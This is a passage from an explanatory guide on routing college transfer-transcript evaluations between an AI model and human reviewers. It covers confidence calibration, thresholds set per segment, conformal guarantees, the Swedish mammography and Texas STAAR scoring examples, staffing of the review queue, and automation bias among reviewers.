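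### Calibration overall and within a segment

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that 90% of the decisions with a score of 0.9 are correct. A score can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for one segment. Suppose 1,000 transcripts get a score of 0.95. Of these, 900 are domestic and the model is right on 873 of them (97%), while 100 are foreign and it is right on 77. It is right on 950 in total, which matches the score, but for the foreign transcripts the score is 18 percentage points too high.

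Nalisnick and colleagues therefore define calibration relative to a chosen way of grouping cases. With only one group, a model that gave every transcript at the example university a score of 0.9485 would be perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 94.85% of them, but identical scores would be useless for routing. A score that is calibrated for several groupings at once, such as by country and by file type, is *multicalibrated*. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a rule for choosing between a person and a model needs calibration fine enough to identify the cases where each does better.

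How well a threshold works also depends on how well the score ranks cases. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A college can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the scores, but rescaling that keeps them in the same order doesn't change the AUROC.

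### Why a higher threshold can hurt one group

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies image and text models trained on five datasets, each containing a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The researchers divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the shortcut, then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy in each group.

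| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Accuracy in the worst group as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or land bird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

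Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three-quarters in the next-worst, so the accuracy gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. On their scale for two-way choices, a confidence of zero means that the model is undecided. A threshold of τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ, which includes right answers as well as wrong ones. The accuracy of what remains is:

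accuracy = share above τ ÷ (share above τ + share below −τ)

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on 1, the model is right on 84% of the group, and a threshold of 1 raises accuracy to 96% on the cases that meet it. If the curve is centred on −0.25, the model is right on 40% of the group, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 32%, because more of the curve lies below −1 than above 1. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, a higher threshold improves accuracy if the model starts out right on more than half of the group and reduces accuracy if the model starts out right on less than half.

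A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still get worse if it contains a cluster of confident errors. In two of the datasets with mixed results, Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group's margins had a long tail on the wrong side.

Training the models to do as well as possible on their worst group largely solved the problem, and a higher threshold then helped every group. This training requires group labels, which a college that buys its system usually cannot arrange. The models in the study are now old, but the arithmetic of the margin applies to any model that produces a score.

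### Language models' confidence when reading documents

A college can get a confidence score from a language model by asking the model to state one, calculating one from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, or asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested all three methods on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using the task of extracting details such as dates and tax numbers from invoices. The AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence, 0.71 for word probabilities and 0.74 for agreement among five answers. At a threshold of 0.5, each method accepted all or nearly all of the extracted values, although about a quarter were wrong.

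Kumar argues that the fault often lies in the document. A model may confidently read a smudged 3 as an 8. A classifier that also used the legibility of the text, the sharpness of the image and the agreement between two differently worded requests reached an AUROC of 0.93 on a small test set of 267 values. Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, which is impossible because only 73.3% of all the values were right. Even a perfect ranking could reach no more than 73.3 ÷ 80, or about 92%.

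Newer models have the same weakness. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on invoices and advertising orders. Stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers were weak at separating correct values from incorrect ones, with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.74. Repeating the question helped little because the models often gave the same wrong value every time.

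Jin and colleagues built a better score by checking whether the text is legible, whether the value appears where it usually does in similar documents, and whether it passes tests such as net plus tax equalling the gross amount. They also checked whether a second model gave the same value. The AUROC rose above 0.9 on all three document collections. With errors limited to 10% of accepted values, coverage was between 49% and 72%, compared with at most 7% using the models' own confidence.

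A college could similarly check that the course credits on a transcript add up to the printed total, and that a full-time year converts to about 30 semester credits. The second check would catch many wrong multipliers, including some that two models agree on.

More information can also raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compared language models' reviews of research papers when given only the abstract and when given the full text. With the full text, nearly all stated confidence scores fell between 0.7 and 1.0, whether or not the predictions were accurate. Models designed to reason at length did little better.

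### Confidence across languages

A confidence threshold that works for transcripts in English may fail for international transcripts in other languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that give a probability for each possible answer, using matching questions in English and up to 13 other languages. For each model, they chose the lowest threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English, then applied it to the other languages.

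| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Across all 13 languages, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. The error rate among accepted answers therefore doubled in Tamil, from 5% to 10%, but rose only slightly in German.

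Setting a separate threshold for each language largely fixed this. With 50 labelled items per language, average accuracy among accepted answers reached 93.7% on new items, and with 200 it reached 94.7%. Using 500 added only another 0.2 points. But restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil reduced coverage to 60%, compared with 85% in English, because the scores were also worse at ranking correct Tamil answers above incorrect ones.

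In some languages, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the model. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6. Du and colleagues also found, in all 23 comparisons, that test questions were easier when translated by a language model than by a human. A college should therefore test its system on real foreign transcripts, since machine-translated domestic ones would probably make it look more reliable than it is.

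A model's confident wording is no more reliable than a numerical confidence score as a sign that its answer is right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o worded its answers with strong confidence, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin.

A single confidence threshold can also send very different shares of each language's cases to review. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, 2026) used small models' confidence to decide which English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu questions to pass to a larger model. The share passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages, which could matter legally where language is closely tied to national origin. Passing on the same share from every language removed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

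The score's usefulness also depended on the task. Its average AUROC for finding errors that the larger model would correct was 0.71 on sorting texts by topic, but only 0.51 on knowledge and reasoning questions. These models were far smaller than the ones a college would probably use, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that a score can safely direct human review comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

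*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that the 7% of women in the AI group with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers found in that group (208 of 244). Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. The software produced no score for 0.8% of women, and the protocol sent mammograms that the software could not process to the standard reading.

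The table combines the full trial's results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Result | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
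| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They matter most for safety because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set a limit of 20% higher in advance, so the trial showed that the new arrangement was not much worse, but not whether it was better. The new arrangement also reduced the radiologists' readings by 44%.

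This trial is good evidence for giving risky cases more human attention, but weaker evidence for an automated path, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The radiologists also saw the scores and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas, which may explain some of the extra cancers found. The score measured the risk of cancer, not the model's confidence. The trial used one reading centre, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

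### How confident trimester errors escape a single threshold

In the example university's figures, 40 of the 54 trimester errors came from using the wrong multiplier. A model that makes this mistake may have read every word and number correctly, so it could easily give the result a high confidence score. The next table assumes that all 40 of these errors get high scores, and applies the threshold of 0.88 to every segment. All the figures are illustrative.

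| Segment | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate | Sent to staff | Wrong before review | Error rate before review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Domestic, semester | 7,900 | 79 | 1.0% | 500 | 89 | 17.8% |
| Domestic, quarter | 1,600 | 48 | 3.0% | 200 | 42 | 21.0% |
| Trimester | 225 | 44 | 19.6% | 75 | 10 | 13.3% |
| International | 600 | 60 | 10.0% | 600 | 204 | 34.0% |
| Illegible or unidentified | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 200 | 38 | 19.0% |
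| All transcripts | 10,425 | 235 | 2.3% | 1,575 | 383 | 24.3% |

The threshold cuts the overall error rate on the automated path from 5.15% to 2.3%, but raises the rate for trimester transcripts from 18% to 19.6%. It sends 65 correct trimester transcripts to staff and leaves 44 of the 54 errors on the automated path. If raising the threshold to 0.97 left 200 trimester transcripts on that path and 42 of them were wrong, the rate would rise further, to 21%.

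### Combining the two signals

The university could use the segment, the score, or both. The table compares five rules, using the same costs as before ($300 for an error and $24 for a review and its delay) and a residual human error of 4%.

| Rule | Transcripts reviewed | Errors remaining | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trimester, international and illegible to staff | 1,800 | 330 | $142,200 |
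| One threshold of 0.88 for everything | 1,575 | 298 | $127,200 |
| The same three segments to staff, 0.88 for the rest | 2,500 | 227 | $128,100 |
| Only trimester to staff, 0.88 for the rest | 1,800 | 263 | $122,100 |
| Only trimester to staff, 0.97 for international, 0.88 for the rest | 2,100 | 227 | $118,500 |

Routing by score alone works better here than routing by segment alone because it sends staff domestic transcripts containing 131 errors that the segment rule would miss. Sending all trimester transcripts to staff as well prevents another 35 errors. The combined rule needs the same 1,800 reviews as the original segment rule but leaves 67 fewer errors, because staff spend less time on foreign transcripts that the model handles well and more on doubtful domestic ones.

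The last rule sets a higher threshold for international transcripts. Suppose 300 of them score between 0.88 and 0.97, and 48 of these are wrong. Their 16% error rate is above the break-even rate, so staff should review them. The 300 with higher scores include only 12 errors (4%) and can stay on the automated path. This rule leaves as many errors as the third rule but requires 400 fewer reviews.

When a college has a useful confidence score, default routing is most valuable for segments where confident decisions are still wrong too often, whatever the threshold. A high error rate in a segment is no longer enough reason to route it by default, because reviewers may be able to catch most of the errors by using the score, as they can for illegible transcripts in this example. To find the segments that need default routing, the college has to measure the error rate in each segment among cases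 where it accepts the model's decision.

Until it has enough labelled transcripts to do that, the third rule is a sensible choice. In this example, it costs $9,600 a year more than the last rule, but it does not rely on the score in the segments where the model makes most mistakes. The savings from any rule that uses the score would also be smaller if staff got more than 4% of the doubtful transcripts wrong.

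### Guarantees for each segment

A threshold chosen on one sample of labelled cases may do worse on new ones. *Conformal methods* account for this without assuming anything about how the model works. Jin and colleagues used one called Learn-Then-Test, which looks for a threshold where there is strong evidence, based on the labelled cases, that the error rate among accepted cases is within a chosen limit. The method also adjusts for the number of thresholds tried.

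In the simplest case, a college tests one threshold and finds no errors in n accepted transcripts. It can then be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most α if (1 − α)ⁿ is no more than 0.05. This requires 59 transcripts for a limit of 5% and 149 for a limit of 2%. If the college finds one error, the 5% limit requires 93. In the trimester example, probably no threshold would pass, so the segment would go to staff by default.

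*Conformal prediction*, a better-known method, produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The Mondrian version calibrates each group separately. For every labelled case in a group, it measures how poorly the correct answer scored. It sorts these n values from best to worst and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores no worse than the cut-off. Within that group, the set will contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, whereas a single cut-off for everyone guarantees this only on average across groups.

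The amount of labelled data in each group limits what this can achieve:

- *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) puts the minimum at 1 ÷ α cases per group, or 50 for a 2% target, and recommends about 100 for a stable cut-off.
- Small groups may get larger sets than they need. The probability of including the right answer can exceed the target by up to 1 ÷ (n + 1). That is 3 points for the smallest group in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), which had 32 cases, and 0.3 points for the largest, which had 355.
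- Smaller and smaller groups cannot lead to a guarantee for each individual case. *pintervals* (2026), which describes software for these methods, notes that such a guarantee is impossible.

A college could accept a transcript automatically when its set contains only one answer, but the guarantee would not apply to the accepted transcripts alone. Suppose 90 of 100 sets contain the right answer and 60 of the 100 have only one answer. If all 10 sets without the right answer are among those 60, 17% of the automatically accepted transcripts get a wrong answer, even though the method has met its 90% target. For routing, a college needs a method that directly limits errors among accepted cases, as Learn-Then-Test can.

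*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that the error limit can also vary across non-overlapping groups, with each group's threshold set from its own cases alone. A college could, for example, set a stricter limit for nursing applicants' transcripts.

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. When researchers ran Google's mammography system alongside normal care at 12 British screening sites, they had to reset its threshold because the data had shifted, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The example university receives enough trimester transcripts to label 100 in a few months. A country that sends eight a year would take more than a decade to supply 100, and by then the old transcripts might no longer resemble the new ones. The university would have to group such countries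 together or send their transcripts to staff by default.

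## Building the automated path and the human queue

Once a college has chosen its segments and thresholds, it needs a procedure that applies them to every transcript in the same order. The order matters because some rules depend on others. For example, the office can't apply a threshold for international transcripts until it has identified which transcripts are international.

### The routing procedure

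The example university could use these steps:

1. Save the file with everything the office knows on arrival, such as the sender, the country and the file type.
2. Look up the sending institution's calendar and credit unit in a table that staff maintain, check that the file is legible, and assign the segment.
3. Send the transcript to the human queue if the institution is not in the table or if two sources disagree about a feature.
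4. Send it to the human queue if its segment is on the default list.
5. Run the model, and send the transcript to the human queue if the confidence score is below the segment's threshold.
6. Draw a random number for each remaining transcript and send a fixed share of them to a person as a random audit.
7. Let the model's decision take effect on the rest.

Whenever a transcript leaves this list, the software should record the reason, the segment, the score, the versions of the model and the table, and any later rule that would have caught the same transcript. To decide whether trimester transcripts still need default routing, for instance, the university has to know how many of the model's errors on them the confidence check would have caught. So it has to run the model on transcripts in the human queue too and store the results, whether or not reviewers see them.

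Some students send both a domestic transcript and a foreign one. The university can route each separately, but it can't finish applying credit to the degree until it has both decisions, so the student has to wait for the slower one to get a final answer.

### Identifying the segment

The router should get the segment from a source other than the model the rule is meant to check. A model that misreads trimester credits as semester credits would probably also label the transcript as coming from a semester college. If the router used that label, the same error would make the decision wrong and send it to the automated path.

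A table of institutions avoids this problem. Each entry needs start and end dates because some colleges have changed calendars. The model's reading of a transcript can still be used to send it to human review, but should never take it out of the queue. For example, if the model finds the word "trimester" on a transcript from a college that the table lists as using semesters, the transcript goes to a person.

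Many transcripts arrive through an electronic exchange, which should identify the sender without anyone having to read the page. The University of California's *Accepted electronic transcript vendors* (2026) lists 11 such sources, of which Berkeley accepts ten. Electronic transcripts may not be machine-readable, though. LSAC, which processes transcripts for American law schools, explains in *Using AI to Evaluate Undergraduate Transcripts* that the files it receives electronically are nearly always images. The router should therefore record the delivery channel and the file type separately.

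Software that checks only for missing information would not catch the trimester problem. ProcessMaker's *Upload Transcripts*, the documentation for a commercial transfer-credit product, describes a "Needs Review" status for transcripts that lack key details such as the student's name, the institution or the course list. A trimester transcript can have all of these details and still get the wrong multiplier.

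The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a simple independent rule of this kind. It uses machine learning to assign standard codes to written reports of workplace injuries, and normally accepts a code if the model's confidence is high enough. For 2020, it had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because such cases were new and common. A text search found these cases, so the rule did not depend on the model classifying them correctly. The Bureau later added COVID-19 cases to the training data and resumed coding such cases automatically.

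### What misrouting costs

Suppose intake misses one trimester transcript in five. Then 60 of the example university's 300 trimester transcripts enter the automated path, where the illustrative error rate of 18% would produce about 11 errors. Reviewers would have left two or three errors in the same 60 transcripts. The confidence check would catch only about two of the 11, because most trimester errors in the example have high confidence scores.

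This calculation assumes that intake misses transcripts at random. If the router instead used the model's reading of the calendar, it could miss exactly the 40 transcripts on which the model uses the wrong multiplier. With 20 others missed at random, the 60 misrouted transcripts would result in about 41 errors.

Misrouting in the other direction wastes reviewers' time. If intake sent 1% of domestic semester transcripts to the human queue by mistake, staff would review 84 a year that the model handles better, at a net cost of about $2,500. The 60 missed trimester transcripts would cost about $1,100 if intake missed them at random.

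An audit of decisions would rarely reveal the missed transcripts. If intake labelled all 60 as domestic semester, they would make up less than 1% of that segment, and a random check of 400 transcripts would include about three of them. Checking the table is more efficient, because correcting one wrong entry fixes the routing of every transcript from that college.

### Matching transcripts to students at UC San Diego

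The office has to match a transcript to the right student before evaluating it. UC San Diego's *Transcript Matching* describes a system that does this for about 60,000 transcripts a year but does not award credit. The system extracts identifying details, compares them with student records, gives each match a confidence score and sends uncertain matches to staff.

The university reports five errors in a validation sample of more than 3,700 records, an accuracy of 99.86%. If that sample is representative of the year's transcripts, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is about 0.06% to 0.32%, or roughly 35 to 190 wrong matches a year. This is a good result for a narrow task with one right answer, but it is not evidence that software can judge whether two courses are equivalent.

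The system handles 225 transcripts an hour, so it could process a year's volume in about 270 hours. At that speed, a student's wait depends almost entirely on the human queue. A correct match also helps with routing, because the office can compare the sender with the colleges listed on the student's application.

### How Texas divides essay scoring

Texas publishes far more detail about how it divides written answers in its school tests, known as STAAR, between people and software. The software is a scoring engine trained on answers that people have already marked. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* sets out the rules in order:

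- Fixed rules give a zero to blank answers, refusals, essays of fewer than nine words and similar cases, without human review.
- About 10% of answers go to people at random.
- Answers with unusual features, such as many words that the engine has not seen before, go to expert scorers.
- Answers with confidence scores in the lowest tenth go to people.

The human scorer does not see the engine's score, and the human's score replaces it. Texas also routes answers by language. People score every answer on the Spanish version of the tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

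In spring 2024, people decided 28.2% of 9,690,388 reading and writing answers. The table shows how often scores for short answers agreed exactly.

| Short answers | Two people agreed | Engine and people agreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

People found the low-confidence answers harder too, but their agreement fell much less than the engine's. This supports sending those answers to people, although agreement doesn't prove that a score is right.

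Texas draws its random sample before the confidence check, so the sample represents nearly all the answers. The example university draws its sample last, so that it audits decisions nobody else would check. It can still estimate the model's overall error rate by combining the audit results with those from the human queue, weighted by volume.

The confidence rule was meant to send a tenth of the answers to people, but it sent over 16%. The agency retrained its engine during the season and rescored everything, and an answer went to a person if either version gave it low confidence. The agency had planned for people to score 25% of all answers, but largely because of this change, they scored about 315,000 more than that. A college that changes its model in the busy season could overload its reviewers in the same way.

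Recording the reasons also showed where human review added little. The retrained engine flagged about 65,000 answers for unfamiliar vocabulary, and human reviewers scored 97% to 100% of them zero, depending on the question. The agency is considering whether such answers still need human review.

Appeals suggest that the automated path still produces doubtful scores. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted for human rescoring received higher scores. As with complaints about transfer credit, this share is not an error rate, and a rescore cannot lower the result. The state also said that people had originally scored some of the appealed answers. But scores rose on 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests Dallas submitted, which is a good reason to check a random sample from that grade.

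Texas has since added a rule based on stakes. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced that, starting in December 2025, people would automatically rescore essays when a student was one point short of the next level. A college could likewise have a person check any decision that leaves a student a few credits short of graduation. This check can cause delay because it can't start until the model has decided and the student's credit total is known. In the first round of rescoring, the Texas Education Agency (2026) sent districts incomplete results for the affected students on January 15 and complete files on January 23.

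### Staffing the busy season

The example university sends 1,800 transcripts a year to the human queue under its original segment rule. If each review takes half an hour, a reviewer with 36 hours a week can handle 72 a week, or more than 3,700 a year. One reviewer therefore seems enough.

The problem is that transcripts may not arrive evenly through the year. If 60% of the 1,800 arrive in ten weeks, that is 108 a week, 36 more than reviewers can handle, and the backlog reaches 360. Clearing it would take five weeks if no new transcripts arrived, but it would take more than six because about 17 a week arrive during the rest of the year. The table shows how the result changes with staffing, review time and the number of transcripts in the queue.

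| Arrangement | Arriving per week | Reviewed per week | Waiting after ten weeks | Wait for the last to arrive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 108 | 72 | 360 | 5 weeks |
| One full-time and one half-time reviewer | 108 | 108 | 0 | Under a week |
| One reviewer, 20 minutes per review | 108 | 108 | 0 | Under a week |
| One reviewer, 2,100 transcripts a year | 126 | 72 | 540 | 7.5 weeks |

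The last row shows the cheapest of the rules that combine segment and confidence. It sends only a sixth more transcripts to people than the segment rule, but its backlog is 50% larger. A college should therefore test a new routing rule against its busiest weeks as well as its annual total.

The most direct solution is to hire extra staff. If each week of waiting costs $6 per transcript, the backlog costs about $18,000 over the year, and a half-time reviewer for the ten weeks would prevent nearly all of that. The reviews would cost about the same whenever staff did them, so the temporary post is worthwhile if recruitment and training cost less than $18,000.

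Texas relies on temporary scorers, who must pass a test before they start. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state hired about 6,000 in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, when the engine would do most of the scoring. The Austin Chronicle reports a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000. The totals differ, but both reports suggest a cut of about two-thirds.

Faster reviews would help as much as extra staff. San Diego State University cut transcript evaluation from eight weeks to two days, even at peak times, by using scanning software to read and record the data (Campus Technology, *San Diego State Slashes Its Transcript Evaluation Time*, 2014). The example university could save reviewers' time by having software fill in course titles and grades, though reviewers would still need to check them.

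Another option is to review the most urgent transcripts first. This can prevent missed deadlines, though it does not shorten the queue. The reviewer can meet every deadline only if, for every w, no more than 72 × w transcripts are due within the next w weeks. If 150 of the 360 waiting transcripts are due within two weeks, the reviewer can finish 144 and needs three hours of overtime for the other six. Students without a near deadline could wait indefinitely, so the university should also set a maximum wait. Even then, students whose transcripts need review will wait longer than others, which may be unfair.

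The university could also send the model's answer as a provisional decision and confirm it later. At the illustrative error rates, about 72 of the 360 provisional decisions, or one in five, would be wrong. That may be acceptable for a student who only wants a rough idea of the credit available. It is much riskier if the student relies on the answer when paying a deposit, choosing courses or turning down another college. A safer version would confirm only the courses that already have an approved equivalent and mark the rest as undecided.

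### Relaxing the rule under pressure

Admissions offices have strong reasons to clear a queue quickly. iTnews quotes Edith Cowan University's associate director of admissions as saying "turnaround time is king". But a rule that staff drop whenever they are busy gives little protection, because most of the difficult transcripts arrive in the busy weeks. If the example university suspended default routing for its ten peak weeks and accepted the model's decisions, 1,080 transcripts would bypass review. About 216 of them would be decided wrongly, compared with 43 after review.

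Accepting only the confident decisions would not solve the problem, because most trimester errors are confident. Saketos and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated queue of medical exam questions answered by two small language models, with agreement among 20 answers as the confidence score. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated the score as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of their best method, which learned the true accuracy from experts' answers.

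Their research does support sending fewer cases to people as the queue grows, but with a rule that accounts for the extra waiting each case causes. Each extra transcript makes the queue one transcript longer until the queue next empties. At the example university, that takes more than 16 weeks for a transcript that joins at the start of the peak and less than seven for one that joins at the end. At $6 a week, the first transcript adds about $100 in waiting costs and the second about $40.

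Saketos and colleagues assume that cases arrive at a steady average rate, so their method mainly responds to the current backlog. A university that knows when its peak will come can act before the backlog forms. For example, it could decide in advance to send only international transcripts to human reviewers by default during the ten-week peak. These transcripts arrive at 72 a week, which is exactly what one reviewer can handle.

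The other 360 transcripts, half trimester and half illegible or unidentified, would then contain about 58 errors instead of 14. The extra errors would cost about $13,000, but the university would save about $6,500 on reviews and avoid the $18,000 cost of waiting. This is better than letting the backlog build up, but hiring a half-time reviewer would be better still if recruitment and training cost less than about $6,500.

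### Running the system silently before launch

Before any of the model's decisions take effect, the college should run the whole procedure alongside its normal work. Staff decide every transcript as usual, without seeing the model's output, while the software records what it would have decided and where it would have sent each case. Testing the model on old transcripts is quicker and a sensible first step, but this trial also tests the intake process and shows how many cases would reach the human queue each week.

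The run should include the busy season. In ten peak weeks, the example university would process about 7,200 transcripts, including 180 from trimester colleges. If the model is wrong on 5.15% and staff on 4%, and their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 640 transcripts. An adjudicator would need to settle these and check a random sample of the rest. Staff should also record the calendar they find on each transcript, so that the university can measure misrouting directly.

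The Texas Education Agency describes a similar exercise, a proof-of-concept study using past answers from the spring 2023 tests, a year before the results above. The agency used those data to choose its rules for unusual answers, and the study also led its technical advisers to recommend retraining the engine during each test season.

The college should set the passing standard before it sees the results and apply it to each segment. Texas requires the engine's exact agreement with people to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below people's agreement with each other. On answers held back from training, the engine beat that standard on average across 16 short-answer questions. But on one question it agreed with people only 77.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 84.1% of the time, a gap of 7.1 points.

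After a successful trial, the university can automate one part of the work at a time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics at first used its injury-coding model only for review. For 2014, it let the model assign 26% of occupation codes but no other codes. The bureau's slides show that it added the type of injury and the part of the body the next year, and the event and source of the injury the year after. By 2019, the model assigned about 85% of all codes. The example university could begin with electronic transcripts from domestic semester colleges, where the illustrative error rate is 1.7%, and use the model to read and convert credits before using it to match courses.

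## Checking that human reviewers catch the errors

The cost rule for choosing segments assumed that staff leave 4% of transcripts wrong in every segment. The true figure depends partly on whether reviewers see the model's answer before they form their own.

### From catch rate to residual error

Suppose reviewers at the example university start from the model's evaluation of each international transcript and correct the errors they find. The model is wrong on an illustrative 22% of these transcripts. If reviewers correct 70% of the errors, 6.6% of the transcripts (0.30 × 22%) are still wrong. That is about 79 of the 1,200 a year, compared with 48 at the assumed error rate of 4%.

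Reviewers also change some right answers to wrong ones. If m is the segment error rate, k the *catch rate* (the share of the model's errors that reviewers put right) and o the share of right answers that they spoil, then:

residual human error = m × (1 − k) + (1 − m) × o

If reviewers change 2% of right answers to wrong ones, the error rate after review on international transcripts rises from 6.6% to 8.2%. The table applies the same two rates to every segment. Its last column gives the catch rate above which review is worth its cost, assuming, as before, that an error costs $300 and a review and its delay cost $24.

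| Segment | Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Catch rate needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Domestic, semester | 2% | 2.6% | Never worthwhile |
| Domestic, quarter | 5% | 3.4% | Never worthwhile |
| Trimester | 18% | 7.0% | 54% |
| International | 22% | 8.2% | 43% |
| Illegible or unidentified | 14% | 5.9% | 69% |

Review slightly lowers accuracy on domestic semester transcripts, because the AI makes few errors on them and reviewers can change its many correct decisions to wrong ones. For illegible transcripts, a catch rate of 70% is barely enough. To bring the error rate on international transcripts down to 4% after review, reviewers would have to catch 89% of the errors.

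*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) suggests that reviewers' catch rate can matter as much as the quality of the AI system. It simulates payments in the US food-assistance programme, where an AI system flags likely errors and a person corrects them. When the chance of correcting a flagged error fell from 80% to 60%, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors using AI-flagged review alone. The same number met it when the AI system's detection rate fell from 80% to 60% instead.

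### How people perform with AI advice

The broadest evidence on people working with AI is now somewhat old. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

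The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI system did better, adding a person made the result worse than using the AI system alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people were right on 81% of bird photographs and the AI system on 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI system with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system.

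This supports sending people the segments where they are more accurate than the model, but only indirectly, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI system's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

Later trials with language models have had mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the clinician's. The 70 clinicians scored 75% without it and 82% or 85% with it, depending on whether they or the model answered first, but they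 did no better than the model alone.

### Deference to a displayed answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output and to discount evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

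These readings did not affect any patient's care, and real screening systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 (30%). But a college sends a segment to human reviewers because the model does badly on it, and 30% is not far above the illustrative 22% error rate for international transcripts.

People can also take the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. A small study of ten British breast-screening readers, also in Sánchez's review, measured how often they detected cancers that an AI system had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the system. A transcript reviewer might similarly check only the courses that the software marks as doubtful.

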